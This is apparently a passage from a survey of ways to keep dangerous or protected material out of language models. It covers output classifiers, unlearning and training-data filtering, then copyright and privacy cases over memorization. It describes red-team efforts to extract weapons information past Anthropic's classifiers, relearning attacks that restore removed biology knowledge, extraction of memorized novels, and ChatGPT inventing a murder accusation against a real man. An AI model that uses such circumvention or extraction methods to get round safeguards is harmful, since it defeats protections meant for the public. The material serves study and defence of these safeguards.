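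*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough measure of over-blocking, although it comes from filtering training documents rather than answers. The researchers flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms related to biological threats. In the data for the last stage of training, this flagged 9.36% of documents. A second program then assessed what the flagged documents were about and cleared nearly half of them, leaving 4.96% of all documents to remove. The second program checked only flagged documents, so these figures do not show how much dangerous material the list missed.

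### Classifiers that judge meaning

That second program was a classifier, a model trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to belong to some category. A developer can run one on a chatbot's answers and block any that score above a threshold. Unlike a string match, a classifier can recognize a threat in wording it has never seen, but it offers no guarantee like MemFree's. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones.

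Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are based on written rules, which the company calls a constitution. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the rules allow help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents. A language model writes training examples from these rules, and the classifiers learn from the examples. To change what gets blocked, Anthropic can revise the rules and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

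According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version, from early 2025, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper successor, which Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and works as follows:

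1. While the model writes, a probe scores its internal state for signs of harmful content.
2. The system averages the score over recent tokens, so a single alarming word is not enough to stop an answer.
3. If the average passes a threshold, a separate classifier reads the question and the answer together. This happens for about 5.5% of traffic.
4. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe slightly more weight, and refuses if the result is too high.

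The probe needs little computation because it uses the internal state that the model has already calculated. For a model with 27 billion weights, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a separate model with only 4 billion weights needs about 8 billion operations. Reading the question along with the answer matters because a reply such as "yes, all of them" can be harmless or harmful depending on what the user asked.

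To test the system, Anthropic paid people to look for ways to get detailed answers to eight weapons-related questions. It was a serious failure if any one method got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Running cost compared with the older design | Serious failures per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
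| Older design, with separate checks on questions and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic, the final system uses about 1% as much computation as Claude Opus 4. It refused about one request in 2,000 (0.05%) during a month-long trial on real traffic. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first version's 0.38%. In the table, however, the older design refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refused a slightly higher share of requests than the two intermediate systems.

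The 0.05% includes any justified refusals, so the rate for harmless requests may be lower. But a low average can still mean frequent refusals for a few people. If one conversation in 500 were about advanced biology, and all the refusals occurred in those conversations, a quarter of them would end in a refusal.

The evidence on serious failures is also weaker than the table suggests. Testers found only one such failure in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the older design's failure rate, they would have found between three and four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The cost savings are much better established than the improvement in protection. Like any filter, a classifier can miss disguised harmful content, and expert testers outside the paid programme did get past the version with two classifiers.

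These results concern weapons, where most people agree on the worst cases. They provide little evidence of how well a classifier would handle abusive language, where the people who label the training examples may disagree about what is abusive.

### WMDP and representation misdirection

A classifier leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model's weights. Much of the research on removing it uses WMDP, a public benchmark from 2024 made up of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover related knowledge rather than truly dangerous details, on the assumption that a model that has lost the related knowledge has probably lost the dangerous details too.

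Each WMDP question has four options, so guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model never sees the options together. Yoon and colleagues object more fundamentally that WMDP does not define a set of training documents to delete or provide a retrained model for comparison. By their strict definition, a low score therefore shows suppression rather than unlearning.

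The best-known early method for lowering the score is representation misdirection, or RMU. For dangerous text, it minimizes

L = average over the text of Σ ‖h(t) − c × u‖²

Here h(t) is the model's internal state at token t, u is a random direction, and c sets how far training pushes the state in that direction. Training drives the internal state towards the same meaningless values whenever the input is about a dangerous subject, which leaves the later layers with little useful information. A second term keeps the internal state on ordinary text close to what it was before this training.

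RMU works well until somebody trains the model again. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, and the score on WMDP's biology questions fell from 64.0% to 26.7%, close to guessing. They then trained the model on 80% of the forgotten material and tested it on the remaining 20%, chosen to overlap as little as possible with the rest. The score rose to 49.8%.

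### Minor Component Unlearning

Xiao and colleagues think relearning is so easy because unlearning changes the wrong part of the model's internal state, which is a list of thousands of numbers. When the model processes different passages from the forget set, these numbers vary mostly along a few directions, called the dominant components. Existing unlearning methods mainly move the state along these directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement.

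For a direction k, they estimate the share of the change that relearning reverses after T steps as

1 − e^(−a × σ² × T)

where σ² is the amount of variation along that direction and a is a constant. Suppose relearning has reversed 90% of the change along one direction. Along another with a hundredth of the variation, it will have reversed only about 2%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore propose Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which subtracts the dominant components from the internal state before calculating the unlearning loss. This pushes the changes into directions that relearning is slow to restore. They tested it with RMU and with another method, MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of certain layers as unlike the originals as possible. Some versions also used CIR, an earlier technique that removes the dominant directions from each update to the weights. The results for biology were:

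| Method | Score after unlearning | Score after relearning | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.0% | 48.7% | 46.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The result in the last row is impressive because the model still scored close to chance after relearning and had lost almost none of its general knowledge. MCU accounts for only part of this result. Adding MCU alone to RMU barely helped, and MLP Breaking with CIR had already brought the score after relearning below 30%. MCU made more difference on the computer security questions, where it lowered the score after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%.

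Xiao and colleagues also emphasize that the gap between the scores before and after relearning fell from 17.0 to 5.7 points for computer security. About half of that reduction came from a higher score before relearning, which isn't evidence of better removal. They have not yet tested whether quantizing the model brings the knowledge back, a common weakness of earlier methods.

### Leaving the subject out of training

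Data filtering tries to avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by keeping the model from learning the subject at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on all the data. For the most heavily filtered model, they chose to remove too much rather than too little, and cut every document that their word list flagged in both stages of training, including 8.42% of the main training data. A less strict version kept flagged documents in the final stage if a classifier judged them acceptable. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

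When the filtered models could not compare the answer options, they scored no better than chance on the biology questions. They scored about the same as the unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading and unrelated knowledge. The filters also removed a lot of ordinary scientific text, so these tests may have missed some losses.

The filtered models also resisted later training on biology for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after training could withstand. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, scrambles the model's internal state. Training the filtered models on the same articles did not restore their knowledge of biology, as one would expect if that knowledge was absent.

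Ten thousand steps is still not much training. It took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost less than $100 at $2 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that good training material is a bigger obstacle than computing power. WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering may therefore do more to stop an amateur than to stop a well-funded group with its own experts.

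The tests also used fairly weak models. The researchers trained the unfiltered model only until it answered half of the standard biology questions correctly. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing material from the science that remains. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists whether this could happen as an open question, along with how to handle subjects whose dangerous and useful parts are hard to separate, such as attacking and defending computer systems.

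Filtering the training data failed when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Circuit breaking did prevent this, so the two methods complement each other. No combination of methods worked when the researchers both supplied the text and trained the model further.

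How much this weakness matters depends on where the text comes from. Someone who already has the paper can read it without a model's help. A model that can search the web is more worrying, since it might find papers the user would have missed and explain them. A company that runs the model on its own servers could even use the weakness to give approved researchers access to a restricted library while withholding it from everyone else.

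### Why filtering suits knowledge better than abuse

Filtering abusive text out of the training data has worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects in which models trained on a smaller amount of toxic text, and later given safety training, were sometimes easier to provoke into producing it than models trained on more. One explanation is that a model needs some abusive text in its training data to learn to recognize and avoid it.

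That does not seem to apply to dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because dangerous biology depends on precise technical facts, whereas abuse is a tendency. The facts appear in a small share of documents, and a model that never sees those documents is unlikely to guess them. But a model can assemble an insult from words it needs for ordinary conversation. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the conclusion in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

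### What later experiments add

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens rather than whole documents, so that a useful article could stay in the training data without its dangerous sentences. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Training an unfiltered model to predict medical text as poorly as the largest token-filtered model took about 1/7,000 of the computation used to train the filtered model. For document filtering, it took about 1/30. Both methods were more effective in larger models.

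Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can still learn when to refuse after medical content is filtered from its training data. After training to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered one and still answered other questions normally. The document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. This is a drawback of the approach in *Deep Ignorance*, which removed whole documents.

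*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combines filtering with suppression. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them for gradient ascent at regular intervals throughout training to make the model worse at predicting medical text. At about 1 billion weights, the resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to return to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone and 0.15 million after filtering followed by RMU.

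The twentyfold improvement is less decisive than it sounds, because 2.09 million tokens is only about a hundredth of 1% of what the model was originally trained on. It also reflects how well the model predicts medical text, not how well it can use medical knowledge. After longer training, the model did about as well on medical questions as a token-filtered one.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026) raised a more serious challenge in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They proved that removing information does not by itself guarantee slow recovery, and they found conditions in which the *Deep Ignorance* models lost their advantage. Developers should therefore treat the 10,000 steps as the result of one set of tests rather than a safety margin.

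The commercial practices described in published reports are less ambitious than these experiments. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data from the training text but left filters for individual harms to future versions.

### A leaked paragraph and a leaked capability

Developers can tolerate more filtering failures for copied text than for dangerous knowledge. If a filter lets through one paragraph of a novel, the rest of the book is still protected. But a single failure of a classifier can give someone the one step they could not work out, and blocking later requests does not undo that. Unlike a copied passage, a model that has the capability can also answer new questions and correct mistakes.

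Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in their survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. They consider suppression enough for copied text in ordinary use, but think dangerous knowledge requires true forgetting, which none of the methods they review achieves. The distinction is less clear in practice. One paragraph of a medical record can do all the possible harm, while a single answer about a dangerous subject is often useless without many others. This is why Anthropic's testers had to get answers to most of the eight questions before a failure counted as serious.

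The best fix depends on whether the developer releases the weights. A classifier or other outer filter runs on the company's servers, so it doesn't protect copies of the model that people run themselves. The developer of an open-weight model has to rely on what the model never learned or cannot easily relearn, which makes filtering the training data worthwhile even if its protection is limited. A company that keeps its weights private can use filtered training data as a second layer behind the classifier, which is still needed to catch dangerous material that the model finds by searching the web.

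## Does the law accept a blocked copy in place of a removed one?

When a chatbot reproduces a newspaper article, the publisher can object to both the answer and the copy it believes the model contains. If an output filter works, no user receives the article and the publisher has no new copy to sue over. But the article is still in the weights, so the filter does not resolve a claim that the developer infringes copyright simply by keeping it there.

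Blocking a model's false accusation against someone limits the damage to their reputation, but it may not satisfy European privacy law, which also covers personal data that a company holds and never shows to anyone.

Courts have long dealt with infringing and defamatory text but have much less experience with model weights. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich reached opposite results on weights a week apart.

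### Song lyrics in Munich, photographs in London

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics but disagreed about whether this amounted to copying. ChatGPT produced the lyrics in response to very simple questions, such as what the refrain of a song was. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* explains that it reproduced them nearly word for word and without internet access, so it could not have looked them up.

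The court concluded that the lyrics must be in the weights because they were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. OpenAI argued that GEMA had to identify the specific data in the model that made up each copy. The court disagreed, which matters in practice because nobody can yet identify the weights that hold a particular text.

EU copyright law covers reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part", and the court decided that this includes memorization. It also refused to apply the exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the judgment as still allowing developers to train under this exception if the model does not memorize the works. On that reading, deduplication or the goldfish loss could make training lawful by preventing memorization.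 An output filter could not, because it leaves the memorized text in the model, although it could have prevented the court's separate finding that ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright.

The same Munich court later ruled against the music generator Suno in a case about six compositions. According to Conventus Law, the court prohibited reproduction both through memorization in the model and in the output. It also ordered Suno to disclose the scale of its use and found the company liable for damages.

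The London case concerned Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, originally challenged the model's training too, but withdrew that claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, explains that the main copyright question left was whether Stability had infringed by importing the finished model into the UK and distributing it there. UK law calls this secondary infringement, which requires an "infringing copy".

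The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible, so Stability could not win just because a model is software. But to infringe, the model had to contain a copy, and she found that Stable Diffusion did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* quotes her as limiting the answer to "the specific facts with which I am concerned".

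| | *GEMA v. OpenAI* | *Getty Images v. Stability AI* |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Nine song lyrics | Photographs |
| Evidence about the model | Simple questions produced the lyrics | The court found no stored copies |
| Legal question | Is memorization a form of reproduction? | Is the imported model an infringing copy? |
| Result | The model contains copies | The model is not a copy |

The courts ruled differently in large part because the facts differed. The Munich court had nearly complete lyrics that could only have come from the model, while the London court found that the model held no copies. Under Smith's reasoning, the result could be different if a claimant shows that a model has memorized a particular work. That may be possible even with Stable Diffusion, since researchers extracted some of its training images in 2023.

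The legal questions also differed, and Getty's appeal could make that difference much more important. According to Tobitt (2025), Getty argues that a model can be an infringing copy without containing an actual copy, as long as making it would have infringed copyright if the training had taken place in the UK. If Getty wins on this point, a developer might be liable for distributing a model that has memorized nothing. Neither a filter nor unlearning would then help, because the objection would be to how the developer made the model.

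Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. In 2026, Pinsent Masons reported in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe the Munich judgment as under appeal too.

### The first case at the EU's highest court

The Munich court expected the EU's Court of Justice to clarify some of these questions in *Like Company v. Google*, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, says Google trained its Gemini models on articles from the publisher's websites and reproduced those articles in the chatbot's answers.

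The Court may not decide this question. Its adviser on the case, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, recommended in his opinion of November 3, 2026 (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*) that the Court decline to answer the questions about training. He says nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on these articles. The publisher's claim also rests on a special right over the online use of press articles, and Szpunar does not regard training as an online use. He discusses training anyway, but warns that some of his views on it are provisional.

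The more immediate issue is that Gemini retrieves articles from the web and bases its answers to news questions on them. Szpunar thinks this can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* takes this as a signal that developers should stop their systems from reproducing news articles.

An output filter suits that problem well, but it may not cover the technical copies that a system makes during retrieval. Szpunar also considers these copies, which may need permission, depending on the circumstances. Advocates General advise the Court but do not bind it. If the Court follows the advice on training, the German appeal will have to proceed without the Court's guidance on whether a model contains copies.

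### How US judges have treated output safeguards

In the United States, a developer that has copied a work can still win an infringement suit if the copying was fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant used, and the effect on the market for it. A filter can't change what the developer copied for training, but it can affect how a court assesses the purpose of the use and its effect on the market.

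A court accepted blocking in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use. He accepted, for that ruling, the plaintiffs' claim that the models had memorized their books. The plaintiffs did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies, and Anthropic had put software between the model and the user to prevent this. Alsup compared this to the limits on what people can read in Google Books, and wrote that the case would have been different if users had received infringing text.

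The ruling strongly supports blocking. The judge assumed that the model contained copies and still ruled for the developer, partly because those copies did not reach users. But the authors had not challenged the filter, so the court had no reason to examine how well it worked. Researchers later recovered nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an author with similar evidence could argue that the filter had failed.

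The ruling also did not excuse everything Anthropic had done with the books. The company settled separate claims over pirated copies for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026 (The Rio Times, 2026, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*).

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided two days after *Bartz*, the important evidence was how little Llama could reproduce. Meta had taken steps to reduce copying, and its expert could not get Llama to produce more than 50 words from any of the authors' books, even with prompts designed to bring out memorized text. Judge Vince Chhabria did not think such short extracts could harm sales of the books. Meta won on fair use, although Chhabria stressed that the authors had presented too little evidence about the market.

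That finding fits the later tests of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which Llama had barely memorized. But a court that saw the results for *Harry Potter*, whose author was not part of the lawsuit, might view Llama differently.

The US Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, took a similar view of safeguards in a May 2025 report. It said that the amount a developer copies for training may count less heavily against fair use if there are effective limits on the model's ability to output protected text. The report does not specify a filter or match length that would guarantee developers protection.

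The Office took a stricter view of the weights. Lemley and Cooper note that the Office treats anything the weights contain as a fixed copy, because the weights are stored in a physical medium. Under this approach, a filter can help a developer argue that a copy is fair use, but the weights still contain the copy. The Office's report does not bind the courts, and Lemley and Cooper point out that it cited no case for this position.

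The law on fair use could still change. The *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft was still pending in November 2026, and the judge had allowed claims about the models' output to proceed. In September 2026, a federal appeals court rejected a fair-use defence from ROSS Intelligence, which had used a competitor's case summaries to train a legal search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its decision does not overturn the reasoning in *Bartz* or *Kadrey*.

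### When do weights contain a copy?

US courts have not decided whether a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of that work. They have mostly rejected the broader argument that a model is an unlawful adaptation of everything in its training data. That argument fails if the model is not substantially similar to the works, but rejecting it does not settle the case of a model from which someone can extract a whole book.

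Under the Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive, reproduce or communicate it for more than a brief period. A file on a disk easily meets this test, even though people need a computer to read it. A language model is a harder case because its weights are stable but its output can vary for the same prompt.

Lemley and Cooper expect courts to decide based on how easily someone can extract the work. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, has represented defendants in some of the cases they discuss, including *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, and discloses this in the article. As of July 2026, he was not working for any clients.

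They begin with two easy cases. Llama 3.1 70B can write out the first *Harry Potter* book from a short opening, and it produces the same text each time under the same settings. They think a court would probably call this a copy, much as it would if the model contained a computer program for producing the book. Thousands of attempts fail to produce any significant part of *Sandman Slim*, so they think the model contains no copy of that book in any meaningful legal sense.

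The difficult cases are works that a model produces only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper compare the model to a tree in which each new token is a branch. If only one attempt in a thousand leads to a page of a novel, it seems odd to claim that the model already contains the novel but none of the other 999 texts. Microsoft Word can also produce any novel if somebody types it, but nobody would say that Word contains the book. Lemley and Cooper conclude that in such cases the model probably holds ingredients for the work rather than a copy.

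They also give a good reason to doubt this conclusion. Suppose the memorized passage has a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing, while each alternative has a one-in-100-million chance. Most attempts will produce one of the alternatives, but the passage is still 100,000 times as likely as any single one of them, which makes it clearly different from the rest.

The result may even depend on the software that chooses the tokens. A program that samples at random would need about a thousand attempts on average to produce that passage, while one that searches for the most probable continuation could find it every time. The weights are identical in both cases, so it is hard to see why the model would contain a copy in one case but not the other.

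Cooper and Grimmelmann avoid this problem by treating a model as a copy of whatever it has memorized. Their definition of memorization does not depend on how easy the work is to extract, so a passage that the model generates once in a thousand attempts can count, since that is far too often to be a coincidence. It still counts if a filter blocks it at the output. They do not say whether such copies are unlawful, so a developer could accept their definition and still argue fair use.

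Cooper is an author of both papers, which disagree mainly about law rather than how models work. Both accept that the information is in the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition fits the technical evidence more easily, but it could make a model a copy of a very large number of works that hardly any user could obtain from it. Lemley and Cooper's test is closer to the harm that users might cause, but under it a better extraction method could turn an unchanged model into an infringing copy.

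### What would follow from finding a copy

If the weights contain a copy, the developer may be infringing even if nobody ever sees the text. Lemley and Cooper point out that copying part of a work can be enough to infringe, and that every new copy of the model also copies any protected text it contains. Companies that publish their weights are at particular risk, because each download adds another copy. Lemley and Cooper think this makes little sense as policy, since the same model becomes a greater legal risk only because of how the company distributes it.

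A successful claimant might also ask the court to order the defendant to change or destroy the model. The *New York Times* requested the destruction of all GPT models that incorporate its articles. Ordering OpenAI to remove only the articles sounds more reasonable, but current unlearning methods can't reliably do that, and retraining without them is expensive.

Lemley and Cooper suggest that a filter could matter even after a court finds a copy in the model, because copyright law ignores trivial copying. Courts consider how noticeable the copied work is as well as how much of it the defendant took. For example, a film can show a whole picture without infringing if the picture appears briefly enough in the background. If a filter leaves users almost no practical chance of obtaining a memorized book, that copy might be trivial in the same way.

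No court has applied the rule to a model, and Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that doing so would extend existing law. They cite a study that found defendants who claim their copying was trivial usually lose. The argument would be especially weak for an open-weight model, because users can run it without the filter. A developer probably has a stronger defense in fair use, which courts have already applied to training.

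Lemley and Cooper would prefer the law to regulate infringing output and not the model's weights. Under such a law, an effective output filter would be enough to comply. They doubt that current US law works this way, and the Munich judgment supports the opposite approach.

### False information about people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be accurate and lets people ask a company to correct or erase inaccurate data about them. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has filed two complaints arguing that OpenAI does not meet these duties.

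The first complaint, from April 2024, was about a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. noyb asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data but could block it on certain prompts. When noyb filed the complaint, it said such a block would also have withheld other information about the person. ChatGPT's blocks on whole names had the same drawback.

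The second complaint, which noyb filed in Norway in March 2025, was much more serious. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT about himself, it described him as a man who had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children.

By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT had begun searching the web when asked about individuals, and it no longer repeated the accusation. OpenAI said that the complaint concerned an older version and that web search had improved accuracy. The change seems to have solved Holmen's immediate problem, but noyb argues that the false data may still be inside the system. It says that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as much as to data it shares, and that hiding false data is therefore not enough.

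noyb's legal point is stronger than its technical one. If a company keeps a false record about someone in a database, it can't meet its duty of accuracy simply by hiding the record from customers. But nobody has shown that ChatGPT stored the murder story. The model may have made it up while answering, in which case there was no false record to delete. The birth date is a better example of information that a model might hold, although it could have been a guess too.

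The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Such a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it is insignificant, taking into account every method that someone is reasonably likely to use. Regulators have to judge this case by case.

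An output filter can make it less likely that someone extracts personal data through a chatbot. It is much weaker evidence that the model itself is anonymous, because the developer, or anyone who obtains the weights, can run the model without the filter. If the model still contains personal data, the developer needs a legal basis for keeping it and has to respond when people ask for corrections. Under its current removal procedure, OpenAI promises only to keep information out of ChatGPT's responses, which does not establish whether the model still contains it.

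noyb asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune the model so that it stops producing false results about Holmen. It also called for a fine. Fine-tuning would change the weights, but it might only suppress the accusation. Even full retraining without any data about Holmen could not guarantee that a new model would never invent another crime, so OpenAI would still need to check what the model produced about him.
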